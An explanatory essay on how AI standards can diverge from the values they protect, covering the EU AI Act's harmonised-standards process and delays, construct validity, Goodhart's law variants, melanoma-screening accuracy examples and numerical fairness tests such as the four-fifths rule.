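# How AI standards come apart from the values they are meant to protect

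## What are AI standards, and which values are they meant to protect?

An AI standard is a published document or rule that sets out how to build, test, run or manage an artificial intelligence system. Committees of experts from companies, universities and civil society write most of them, and companies mostly follow them by choice. But lawmakers have come to rely on them. A law on AI usually states its aims as values, such as safety, fairness or fundamental rights, while standards set out what a company has to do in practice.

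The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a simple example of a mismatch between AI standards and the values they are meant to protect. It helps an organisation set up a management system for AI, and auditors can certify that the organisation has done so. A company that sells CV-sorting software could meet the standard in full. But the European Union's AI Act treats such software as high-risk and requires a quality management system for it. The European Commission's published answers on AI standards explain that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match that requirement. The company would hold a genuine certificate, but job applicants might still lack the safeguards that the Act was meant to give them, and the certificate would not show this.

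### Values, proxies and detached standards

Values here are the goals of the law. The AI Act aims for a high level of protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025), which requests the European standards, adds democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection. It also includes a commercial aim, so the standards are meant to support the development and uptake of AI in the single market as well as protect these values.

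Fairness and safety cannot be measured directly, so whoever writes a standard picks a measurable proxy, such as an error rate or a signed risk assessment. Suppose, for example, that 5 of every 100 job applicants are suitable, and a standard requires screening software to classify at least 90% of applicants correctly. Software that rejects everybody is right about 95 of them and passes, without finding a single suitable person. In its request, the Commission guarded against this reading of "accuracy" by defining it as the capability of a system to perform the task for which its makers designed it, and by warning against confusing that with "statistical accuracy", which is only one possible metric.

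A standard has become detached from its value when a company meets the standard but does not serve the value, and nothing in the standard reveals the failure. The screening software is an example as long as the standard covers only the overall share of correct answers. If the standard also covered the share of suitable applicants the software finds, that figure would be zero and would reveal the failure. Standards also fail when companies ignore them or auditors miss a breach. An inspector can find those failures by comparing what the company did with what the standard requires, but the same comparison does not reveal a detached standard, because the company has met the requirements.

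The standards that bear on AI fall into three kinds:

- **Measures and thresholds** turn a value into a number, such as a maximum error rate, or the quantity of computation in training above which a law treats an AI model as needing extra safeguards.
- **Required procedures** oblige someone to carry out an activity, such as a bias audit or a review by a person.
- **Management systems** concern the organisation more than any single product, and consist of policies, responsibilities, records and regular reviews. ISO/IEC 42001 belongs here.

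Some of these rules are in legislation, but most come from standards bodies, which write standards by consensus among their members. ISO (the International Organization for Standardization), IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission), the United Nations telecommunications agency ITU and the engineers' association IEEE work worldwide. CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, are responsible for writing the standards for the AI Act.

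### From legal requirement to harmonised standard in the EU

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its most detailed requirements concern high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software, exam scoring, credit scoring and AI in robot-assisted surgery as examples. These requirements apply mainly to the provider, the organisation that develops a system and places it on the market. The organisation that uses the system is called the deployer.

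The Act's rules for these systems are essential requirements, which fix the result but leave the technical means open. For example, Article 9, on risk management, requires that the risk remaining after a provider has taken precautions be "judged to be acceptable". *Standard Setting*, a guide to the standard-setting process by Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2022, last updated July 2025), explains that a standard could specify to whom the risk must be acceptable, how to reach that judgement, when to consult the people affected, and which hazards any competent practitioner should have considered.

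The Commission starts by sending the standards bodies a formal request. It consults them on a draft, and representatives of the member states' governments approve the text. The bodies may refuse, but according to Pouget and colleagues they usually accept, even when they doubt that they can meet the deadline. In its 2025 request, the Commission asks for specifications that cover every element of Article 9, and it treats risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. For the standards as a whole, it asks for "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable, and it instructs CEN and CENELEC to gather expertise in fundamental rights and data protection.

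JTC 21, the joint committee on AI that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. Experts join through their national standards bodies. CEN and CENELEC do not pay them, and confidentiality rules bar them from revealing working drafts. Commission officials attend the meetings as observers and counsellors but do not write the text. Once a working group has agreed on a draft, the national bodies comment on it during the enquiry stage and later vote on a revised version. Their comments often conflict. The experts can then look for a compromise, reject some of the comments, or drop the disputed material. Pouget and colleagues note that dropping material may leave a standard that no longer covers everything the Commission requested. That is a real possibility for Article 9, because countries could disagree on the question "acceptable to whom?"

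After a successful vote, CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, usually for sale. The Commission then assesses it against the request and the Act. In some other fields the Commission hires outside consultants to judge whether drafts are suitable, but for the AI Act it judges them itself. If the standard passes, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The standard then carries a presumption of conformity, which means that market surveillance authorities and courts presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers.

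The presumption of conformity is the main reason it matters in law when a standard fails to protect the value it was meant to protect. According to the European Commission, the presumption shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, who have to disprove conformity. A provider can ignore the standard and work from the text of the Act, but then does not get the presumption. If a cited standard fails to protect its value, a provider who followed it is still presumed to conform. An authority must then demonstrate the failure, and may need evidence that the standard did not require anyone to collect.

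As one safeguard, the Commission requires each harmonised standard to include an annex, Annex Z, that matches the standard's clauses to the Act's requirements and identifies relevant requirements that the standard omits or covers only in part. Readers can use Annex Z to find these gaps, but they can't tell from it whether the clauses in the standard protect anyone.

### The ten subjects, and what exists so far

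The Commission's request covers ten subjects. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's official quality portal, Portail Qualité, lists the main JTC 21 documents as of July 2026. The table matches these documents to the ten subjects by their titles. "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

| Subject of the request | Article of the AI Act | Main JTC 21 document |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 |
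| Governance and quality of datasets | 10 | prEN 18284; prEN 18283 on bias |
| Record keeping through logging | 12 | prEN 18229-1 |
| Transparency and information for users | 13 | prEN 18229-2 |
| Human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229-3 |
| Accuracy | 15 | prEN 18281, on computer vision |
| Robustness | 15 | No title on robustness in the list |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 |
| Quality management, including monitoring after sale | 17 | EN 18286:2026, cited in October 2026 |
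| Conformity assessment | 43 | prEN 18285 |

The last subject, conformity assessment, is the check that a system meets the requirements. Depending on the system, the provider does this check alone or brings in an outside body.

JTC 21 had published 18 documents by July 2026 and had 35 in development. But much of what it has published is outside the ten subjects, such as a technical report on environmentally sustainable AI and a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists.

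The timetable for the requested standards has slipped repeatedly. In May 2023, more than a year before the Act was final, the Commission asked for them by 30 April 2025. CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays in September 2024 and then missed the deadline. On 23 June 2025 the Commission replaced the request, partly to align it with the final Act, and set a new deadline of 31 August 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) records that CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline too. In October 2025 the technical boards of the two bodies adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes as an exceptional package of measures. They told JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, and they aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

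By then the EU's legislators were changing the law itself through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI. A footnote in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) dates the Parliament's position to 16 June 2026 and the Council's decision to 29 June. European Parliament Research gives 29 May as the adoption date, but the text in the Official Journal is the better authority. The regulation is dated 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

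It postpones the rules for high-risk systems. For uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, the starting date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. In the recitals, the European Parliament and Council cite the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons. The standards are formally optional, so the Act's requirements could have applied without them. But the legislators would not enforce the requirements until the standards were ready, so the committee's delay also postponed legal protection for job applicants and borrowers by up to sixteen months.

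The postponement has also failed to satisfy those who think the Act is too demanding. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only given itself more time.

One of the requested standards has now been adopted and cited in the Official Journal. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, which covers the quality management system that a provider must have, on 12 July 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as the first standard in support of the Act. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert dates the citation to 14 October 2026. The other requested standards were still in development that month, according to European Parliament Research, so nine of the ten subjects had no cited standard. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027. The Commission had not yet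 requested any standards for general-purpose AI models, the category that includes large language models, by October 2026. It points their providers to a voluntary code of practice, which brings no presumption of conformity.

The way JTC 21 works still draws criticism. On 27 November 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness about how the standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

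### Standards outside the European system

Experts from most countries meet in a different committee, SC 42, which ISO and IEC run jointly. By July 2026 it had published 44 AI standards, including ISO/IEC 42001, and was developing 48 more. Their topics range from basic terminology to the robustness of neural networks, and current drafts cover human oversight and AI that nudges people's behaviour. These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

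European standards bodies prefer to adopt international standards, which keeps requirements consistent across borders and fits world trade rules. For the AI Act, however, the Commission lets CEN and CENELEC build on an ISO or IEC standard only if it is compatible with the Act's purpose and approach, including the Act's definitions and the Union's values. ISO/IEC 42001 did not meet this condition as a quality management standard, which is why EN 18286 exists.

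The best-known US document is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published in January 2023. It too is voluntary. It groups the work under four headings, "govern", "map", "measure" and "manage", and describes the qualities of a trustworthy system, including safety, privacy and the management of harmful bias. It sets no pass mark, so each organisation decides how much risk to tolerate.

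### Why lawmakers use standards

The case for standards is strong. A parliament lacks the expertise and time to write test methods for exam-scoring software and surgical robots, and the methods would be out of date by the time it finished. Pouget and colleagues describe a European division of labour in which legislators set the required outcome and technical experts specify the current state of the art, which they can revise without amending the law.

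Standards also give companies certainty. Without them, each provider would have to work out alone what "acceptable" risk means, and authorities in 27 countries might each interpret the word differently. The Commission also argues in its request that, because the standards concern performance and do not prescribe a technology, they help companies, especially smaller ones, compete on equal terms, and they indirectly lower costs for consumers.

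Standards have worked well in older fields. Pouget and colleagues give the example of lead in food. Specialists work out how many parts per million are tolerable and a laboratory tests a sample, so a food company can sell a safe product without knowing any toxicology. The limit can stand in for safety because long experience has tied the two together. Pouget and colleagues doubt that the experts working on the AI Act's standards can produce similar figures, because AI is too diverse and lacks decades of use to draw on. Standards for high-risk AI will more likely describe processes that work only if people with the right expertise carry them out and use their judgement.

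## How does a measure come apart from the value it stands for?

A limit on lead in food works because the lead itself does the harm. Most proxies in AI standards are less closely connected to the value behind them, and the connection can fail at two points. A measure may miss the value from the start, which social scientists discuss as a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures the concept its makers say it measures. Or it may track the value quite well until companies have a reason to score well on it, a failure known as Goodhart's law. A standards body that picked the wrong measure needs another one, but if a good measure has become a target, the body has to protect it from the people aiming at it.

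### Measures that never captured the value

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought the idea of construct validity from the social sciences to computer systems. A construct is a concept that nobody can observe directly, such as fairness, a teacher's effectiveness or a defendant's risk of reoffending. Researchers have to infer it from things they can observe, and every such inference rests on assumptions. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms blamed on unfair software come from a mismatch between the construct and its measure, and that computer scientists tend to overlook the mismatch because they treat the two as the same thing.

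Jacobs and Wallach's clearest example comes from American health care, where programmes give extra help to patients with complex illnesses and use software to pick the patients who would benefit most. The designers of many such systems assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most, and they measured need by the cost of a patient's care. But cost also depends on whether a patient can get care, and Black and white patients with similar needs had very different costs. Jacobs and Wallach draw on an analysis by Obermeyer and colleagues, who examined one of these systems and found that only 18% of the patients it selected were Black. Given the wide racial gaps in American health, one might have expected the opposite pattern. The measure failed to track need even though nobody had gamed it. A standard that tested only how well the software predicted costs could have passed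 it, because its designers had built it to predict costs.

Reliability is simpler to check than validity. A measure is reliable if it gives the same result when the thing measured has not changed. Britain's Universal Credit benefits system added up a claimant's wages over a one-month window that began when the person applied. Someone who earned £1,000 a month and was paid on 30 March and 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and would lose benefits as a result. Jacobs and Wallach point out that the developers might have found the fault by moving the start of the window and checking whether the result changed. Reliability does not guarantee validity, however, since a hospital's billing records may give the same figure every time and still be a poor guide to who is ill.

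For validity itself, Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects. The examples in the table are theirs.

| Aspect of validity | Question to ask | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | A teacher with 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole concept and nothing else? | A court risk score counts new arrests as reoffending, though police make false arrests and miss crimes |
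| Convergent | Does it agree with other sound measures of the same concept? | A teacher got a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents |
| Discriminant | Does it pick up some other concept by accident? | Predicted care costs varied with race |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that its makers left out of it? | Black and white patients with the same predicted costs differed in health |
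| Hypothesis | Does it bear out what researchers already believe about the concept? | Income, as a measure of social status, would probably show the known link between status and health, with exceptions such as wealthy students |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Schools "teach to the test" |

Convergent validity can be misleading because measures that agree may share a fault. The risk score in the table is COMPAS, which courts in the United States use to assess defendants. It would probably agree well with other risk scores because many of them also count arrests, and the agreement would hide the fault they share. A committee could miss a shared fault in the same way if it checked a new AI test against older tests built from the same data.

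Jacobs and Wallach also insist that validity is a matter of degree and never "a yes/no box to be checked". But a product must either pass or fail a standard, so somebody on the committee has to decide how much validity is enough and weigh it against feasibility. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) lists feasibility, which covers time, money and computing power, among the marks of a good measurement, beside validity, reliability and usability. Health-care costs were a tempting proxy partly because they are much easier to predict than who would benefit from care. Easy measurement still attracts developers, who now use language models to judge the output of other models. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the framework of Jacobs and Wallach to this use of language models.

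### Measures that fail once they become targets

Goodhart's law began as an observation about money. In the early 1970s central banks started setting targets for the money supply to control inflation, and each country chose the measure of money whose relationship with national income had been most stable. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The British economist Charles Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that an "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by people who want to use it for control. His paper, *Problems of Monetary Management*, is easiest to find in a 1984 reprint.

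In the encyclopaedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart calls his remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. The oil shock and the property bust of 1973–74 would have disturbed the figures anyway, but he was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets. The people under control change their behaviour to meet the target, but he adds that the authorities also have an incentive to show success and may ignore manipulation when they notice it. Later versions of the law usually omit this second point.

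The version most people quote is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She took up an earlier formulation by Keith Hoskin in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), her article on the inspection of British universities, which argues that audit acquires a life of its own and endangers the work it is supposed to check. Her sentence is catchier than Goodhart's but also more sweeping, because it suggests that this happens to every measure used as a target, whereas Goodhart described a tendency.

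*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms by which a measure can diverge from the value it stands for: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Its examples come mostly from schools and windmills, but each mechanism has a counterpart in standards.

Regressional error appears whenever somebody selects by an imperfect score. Suppose a purchasing standard tells hospitals to buy the diagnostic tool with the highest test score. Write S for the score, V for the tool's real quality and e for the error in the test, so that S = V + e. If V and e are independent and follow normal distributions (bell curves) with a mean of zero, the expected quality of a tool with score s is:

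E[V | S = s] = s × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(e))

Var stands for variance, a measure of how widely a quantity is spread. The fraction is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences in quality. If quality and error have equal variances, the fraction is one half, so a score of 2 implies an expected quality of 1. The rest of the score is luck, and a hospital that tested the winning tool again on fresh cases should expect a score of about 1. Scores still overstate quality when tools are selected by a pass mark. If both variances equal 1, the tools that score above 2 have an average score of about 2.6 and an average quality of about 1.3.

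The test is still useful. In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the post that first set out the four variants, Garrabrant observes that the tool with the highest score is still the best bet. The buyer goes wrong only by taking the score at face value. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this as the easiest variant to beat and advises "just use Bayes", which here means multiplying by the fraction, provided that someone has estimated the size of the error. A reply, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects that Goodhart was not talking about regressional error, and that a definition wide enough to include it covers a great deal. The objection is fair, since the discount arises even if no one reacts to the test, but a standards body still has to allow for the discount.

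Extremal error occurs when selection pushes products into a range where nobody has checked the link between measure and value. Suppose a standard grades the instructions for an AI system by the number of risks they describe. Instructions with ten risks probably inform a user better than instructions with two. But a provider who wants the top grade lists five hundred, and no user reads them. The committee that wrote the standard may have found a real correlation in the instructions it studied, but its sample contained no documents like this one. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. The committee may have assumed too simple a relationship from the start, or the relationship itself may change beyond a certain point. According to *Embedded Agency*, extremal error is harder to foresee than regressional error because the change tends to be abrupt.

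In the causal variant, an intervention raises the measure without advancing the value it stands for. Suppose a survey finds that companies with detailed risk logs have fewer accidents, because careful companies both keep logs and prevent accidents. A committee then makes logs compulsory, and careless companies start keeping them but remain careless. The correlation in the survey was sound, and an insurer who used it only to choose clients would have done well. It fails only when an intervention, such as a standard, makes companies keep logs.

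Adversarial error requires a second party with its own goals. If a standard caps the number of complaints per thousand users, the provider can improve the system or hide the complaint form five menus deep, which is easier. Manheim and Garrabrant compare such cases to the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward. Garrabrant regards adversarial error as the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law. A provider may also exploit the other three kinds of error by looking for an extreme case or a causal shortcut that the committee missed.

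### When further optimisation does harm

In the regressional example, real quality keeps rising with the score, but more slowly. In other cases it stops rising or falls. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms it. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the error's distribution, which describes how often very large errors occur. These are extremely rare when the tail is light, as in the bell curve, but a heavy tail makes them just frequent enough to dominate the top of a ranking.

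Their proof assumes that the size of the error is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop that assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They model optimisation as a threshold m that rises without limit and examine what happens to the goal among the cases that exceed it.

When goal and error both follow the bell curve, and the goal varies more than the error, the average goal among the selected cases grows in proportion to m. If a is the variance of the goal, b that of the error and c their covariance (how far they move together), the multiplier is (a + c)/(a + b + 2c). When c is zero, this is the same fraction as in the hospital example. But among the cases above the bar, the correlation between measure and goal shrinks towards zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this outcome benign. For a buyer, this means the tools at the very top of a ranking are good on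 average, but the buyer can learn little from their order about which is best.

In their second case, the goal has a light tail, the error has a heavy one, and large errors tend to occur where the goal is low. As the bar rises, the average goal among the selected cases falls towards zero, its minimum. The speed of the fall depends on the shape of the error's distribution. With a shape parameter of 3, for instance, each doubling of an already high bar cuts the average goal to about a quarter. Surprisingly, a lighter tail within this family of distributions makes the fall faster, so the result depends on how error and goal are related as well as on the weight of the tail.

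In AI standards, ordinary noise in a test may be tolerable because it cannot raise a bad product's score very far. A loophole may be more harmful if it adds more to the score than any genuine improvement could, especially if the makers of the worst products have the most reason to use it. A stricter pass mark could then remove products that don't use the loophole and keep those that do.

The result for the second case rests on one constructed example and does not show how common such errors are. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, because the true goal has no formula and so the error has no known distribution. They are writing about training general-purpose AI, and they conclude that developers need a firm limit on how hard they optimise. Their argument applies only partly to standards. No committee can write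 a formula for patient safety, but an authority can count missed cancers afterwards if somebody has kept the records.

### The melanoma example

Cancer screening shows that a high accuracy score can mislead with little gaming. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2026) starts with a skin cancer app that its makers advertised as 99.8% accurate. Accuracy is again the overall share of correct answers. Because melanoma, the cancer in question, is rare in the general population, a tool can score well by telling everyone they don't have it, just as the hiring software can by rejecting everybody.

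Suppose 200 people in a population of 100,000 have melanoma. One tool returns "no" for everybody. Another has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it finds 90% of the people who have melanoma, and a specificity of 95%, meaning it clears 95% of the people who do not.

| | Always "no" | 90% sensitivity, 95% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found | 0 | 180 |
| Melanomas missed | 200 | 20 |
| Healthy people wrongly flagged | 0 | 4,990 |
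| Correct answers | 99,800 | 94,990 |
| Accuracy | 99.8% | 95.0% |
| Average of sensitivity and specificity | 50% | 92.5% |

The useless tool would pass a standard that required 99% accuracy, and the useful one would fail. The useful tool does raise many false alarms, since only about 3.5% of the 5,170 people it flags have melanoma. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the false alarms affect patients and clinics, which the accuracy figure does not measure.

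The AI Act avoids the crudest version of this mistake. Article 15(1) requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their life, and the Commission has made clear that "accuracy" here does not mean statistical accuracy. A melanoma detector would probably count as high-risk, because EU law already regulates it as a medical device. Its provider would have to list and justify the metrics used and report the expected accuracy, both overall and for specific groups of people. But the Act does not give a number for the appropriate level or a method for reaching one. Article 15(2) says the Commission shall encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, though Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found it uncertain whether anyone was developing them.

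In January 2026, the work programme of CEN and CENELEC listed the European standard that was to supply the method as prEN 18229-2, "Accuracy and robustness", and gave its status as under drafting. By July, the list on Luxembourg's quality portal had a title on transparency under that number and no title on robustness, so the committee appears to have rearranged its drafts. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the standard to explain how to select, measure and document metrics, but to leave open how many errors are too many. European standards bodies usually avoid such questions, and researchers have not agreed on acceptable error rates across so many uses.

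### Four choices that decide who bears the errors

If the standard leaves these questions open, providers will answer them. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four choices that anyone evaluating a system's performance must make. Each looks technical but shifts harm from some people to others.

A provider first chooses metrics, and if it chooses plain accuracy, a missed melanoma counts the same as a false alarm. Suppose instead that one missed melanoma counts as much as U false alarms. The tool that always returns "no" misses 200 melanomas, so its weighted error total is 200U. The useful tool misses 20 and raises 4,990 false alarms, so its total is 20U + 4,990, which is lower once U exceeds about 28. Someone who thinks an untreated cancer is worse than 28 unnecessary appointments should therefore prefer the useful tool, but a provider who reports plain accuracy has set U at 1, perhaps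 without noticing. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that using any such factor is ethically disputable, because it implies that a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health service.

Most evaluations use several metrics, so the provider also has to decide how to balance them. A common solution is the F1 score, which combines recall (another word for sensitivity) with precision, the share of flagged people who really have the disease. Suppose two tools screen the same group of people, 200 of whom have melanoma. One has a recall of 90% and a precision of 60%, and the other has the two figures reversed. Both get an F1 score of 0.72, but the first misses 20 melanomas and wrongly flags 120 healthy people, while the second misses 80 and wrongly flags about 13. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues favour reporting the metrics separately because the combined score hides such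 differences. The Act's documentation rules require accuracy figures by group of people but do not expressly require a breakdown by metric. Even with separate reporting, someone still has to make a value judgement about how high each figure must be.

The choice of test data determines which patients the provider counts errors for. Suppose a test set contains 190 melanomas on light skin and 10 on dark skin, and a tool finds 176 of the former and 4 of the latter. Its overall sensitivity is 90%, but it misses six of the ten melanomas on dark skin. With only ten cases, the true share missed on dark skin could plausibly be anywhere between about 26% and 88%. Developers try to prevent such gaps by giving every part of the data the same mix of sex, age, ethnicity and diagnosis. Balancing more characteristics takes more data, so when data run short, they often balance each characteristic separately.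 Women and Black patients may then both be present in the right proportions while Black women are almost absent. A tool may also look better in testing than it would with new patients if pictures of the same patient end up in both the training data and the test data.

Finally, somebody has to set the threshold at which performance is good enough. Comparing the tool with a human expert requires deciding whether the expert should be average or excellent, and whether the tool must match the expert on every metric or only on one. The threshold also depends on how the tool is used. If a hospital uses it in place of yearly examinations by a dermatologist, its mistakes affect patients who would have seen a specialist, so Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that it should outperform dermatologists. If it only supplements visits to a family doctor, a lower level may be enough, since many patients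 would otherwise get no specialist check. Where the tool does something that nobody did before, there is no existing performance to compare it with, and the provider must judge directly how much harm is tolerable. The provider must also account for uncertainty, because comparing only the best estimate with the threshold leaves patients with the risk that the true figure is lower.

The analysis by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues is conceptual. They take their examples from published research on melanoma and did not study how companies make these decisions. They also set aside the EU's rules for medical devices, which may restrict the maker of a cancer app more than the four choices suggest. A provider of CV-sorting software has no second set of rules to narrow its options.

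### When an imperfect measure is still worth using

These problems are not a reason to abandon measures, because without one, someone still has to decide whether a system is good enough, and that person's judgement also contains errors. The formula for regressional error applies to the person as well as the test. If the error in a test has the same variance as real quality, then on average half of a high score's margin above the mean reflects real quality. If the error in an official's impressions has three times that variance, the share for a high opinion is only a quarter, so the test is the better guide.

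Measures also leave records that other people can check. Obermeyer and colleagues could show what was wrong with the health-care software because they could compare its predictions with the patients' actual health. Other researchers could analyse COMPAS's scores and show that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. A judge's or doctor's private impressions would have been much harder to examine. But informed judgement is sometimes more accurate than a measure. The people who gave the low-scoring teacher excellent reviews had seen her work, while the formula used only her pupils' test results. Jacobs and Wallach also warn against calling any score objective, as the makers of COMPAS did, because the label hides the assumptions behind the score.

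So a measure is worth using if it does better than the realistic alternative, and that can change once people start to aim at the measure. It is most likely to stay useful when the easiest way to raise the score is to serve the value. Lead limits meet this condition, since a food company can hardly pass the test without removing the lead unless it cheats on the sample, but the complaint cap does not. Before a committee publishes a standard, it can look for problems by asking how a company that cared only about passing would try to pass.

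The strength of the pressure to score well also matters. Garrabrant's remedy for extremal error is to choose options that score well but stay within the range where someone has checked the measure. A pass mark within that range does this better than a ranking, because a company gains no legal benefit from far exceeding it. But a pass mark concentrates the temptation to game the measure on companies that fall just short.

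Garrabrant suggests keeping the measure secret to guard against adversarial error. This is impossible with a published standard, but the test cases can stay secret even when the method is public. A provider would then know that its tool must find melanomas without having seen the test photographs. Using more than one measure also helps, but only if their errors are independent. Majka and El-Mhamdi propose combining several proxies for the same goal so that their errors partly cancel. Averaging five risk scores that all count arrests, however, would not remove the error they share.

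The most direct protection is to check the outcome from time to time. A standard for melanoma tools could require providers to compare the tools' results with doctors' diagnoses a year later. The tool that always returned "no" would fail that comparison at the first confirmed cancer.

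## Can a fairness standard be written as a number?

No test can settle whether an employer treated a job applicant fairly in the way a biopsy can settle whether a patient had melanoma, because people disagree about what fair treatment is. Regulators have still used numbers to look for unfairness since the 1970s, and standards bodies now list formulas for measuring it. These formulas can show that a tool treats two groups differently. But a tool usually can't count as fair under all of them at once, and the choice among them affects which applicants lose out.

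### Discrimination in law and fairness in statistics

In France, the campaign group Global Witness found that Facebook showed ads for preschool teachers to women 93% of the time and ads for mechanics to women 6% of the time, although the ads targeted neither sex. Napolitano (2026) reports in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* that Meta, Facebook's owner, told the French equality regulator that its algorithms look for the people most interested, much as a sports brand advertises in a sports magazine. The regulator still found discrimination in October 2025, as its Dutch counterpart had in February. The percentages were important evidence, but the regulator also had to judge whether Meta's reason justified them.

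EU law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating a person less favourably than someone in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic, such as sex or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination means applying an apparently neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Most AI systems use neutral data that correlate with a protected characteristic, as a postcode may correlate with ethnicity, rather than the characteristic itself. In *Fairness in Agreement With European Values*, Bringas Colmenarejo, Nannini and colleagues (2022) expect the indirect form to cover more algorithmic discrimination, but they describe its tests as open-ended and often hard to apply.

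The answer also depends on the setting. ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021) gives the example of age, which may be an unacceptable basis for hiring but a critical one for choosing medical treatment. A court that finds discrimination can also order a remedy, such as compensation or a change to the practice.

Computer scientists more often define fairness as the equality of some statistic between groups, such as the share of job applicants an employer selects. The calculation doesn't include the employer's reasons, and a bad result doesn't entitle anyone to compensation. Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues (2019) warn in *This Thing Called Fairness* that people from different disciplines misunderstand each other because they use the word "fairness" for different ideas.

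*It's complicated* (Meding, 2025) says that the AI Act draws on both traditions. The law student Deman (2026), in *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems*, argues that the Act mainly regulates bias as a technical property of a product and leaves discrimination to be judged under existing equality law. An abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Davis & Schwemer on Fairness in EU AI Law* (2026) describes the legal meaning of "fairness" as unclear, so even lawyers have no settled definition to give engineers. A provider could follow a harmonised standard on bias and still lose a discrimination case, because following the standard creates a presumption of conformity only with the AI Act.

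### The four-fifths rule

The best-known numerical fairness standard is the four-fifths rule in American employment law. It compares groups' selection rates, meaning the share of each group's applicants whom an employer picks. If one group's rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate, officials generally treat the gap as evidence of "adverse impact". An advisory panel in California wrote the rule in the early 1970s, and four federal agencies adopted it in 1978 in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures.

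The agencies called it a rule of thumb and explained a year later that it was "not intended as a legal definition" but as a practical way to direct their attention to serious gaps. Under the guidelines, a smaller gap can count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one can be excused if it is based on too few people. A gap also does not decide the case, because the employer can answer that the selection method is related to the job and necessary for the business. The applicant can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory method that the employer refused to use. In April 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but applicants can still sue under the statute.

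Software developers have turned this first step into a test of fairness. In *The Four-Fifths Rule Is Not Disparate Impact*, Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) criticize researchers for naming a metric "disparate impact" when it reflects only one part of the law on disparate impact, the American counterpart of indirect discrimination. Popular fairness toolkits then included the metric. A developer who sees a ratio of 0.81 may conclude that the tool is fair or lawful, although the agencies that adopted the rule never said that passing it guaranteed either.

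The objection matters in practice because the ratio can mislead outside the setting that officials had in mind. Suppose a benefits office uses software to look for fraud, and the software clears 98% of claimants from one group and 90% from another. The ratio is 0.92, which passes the four-fifths test easily. But the software flags 2% of the first group and 10% of the second, so members of the second group are investigated five times as often. Deman describes the Dutch tax authorities' fraud software, which gave higher risk scores to people without Dutch nationality. The authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of families. A four-fifths test of the share of families cleared might have missed such a gap if the software flagged only a small part of each group.

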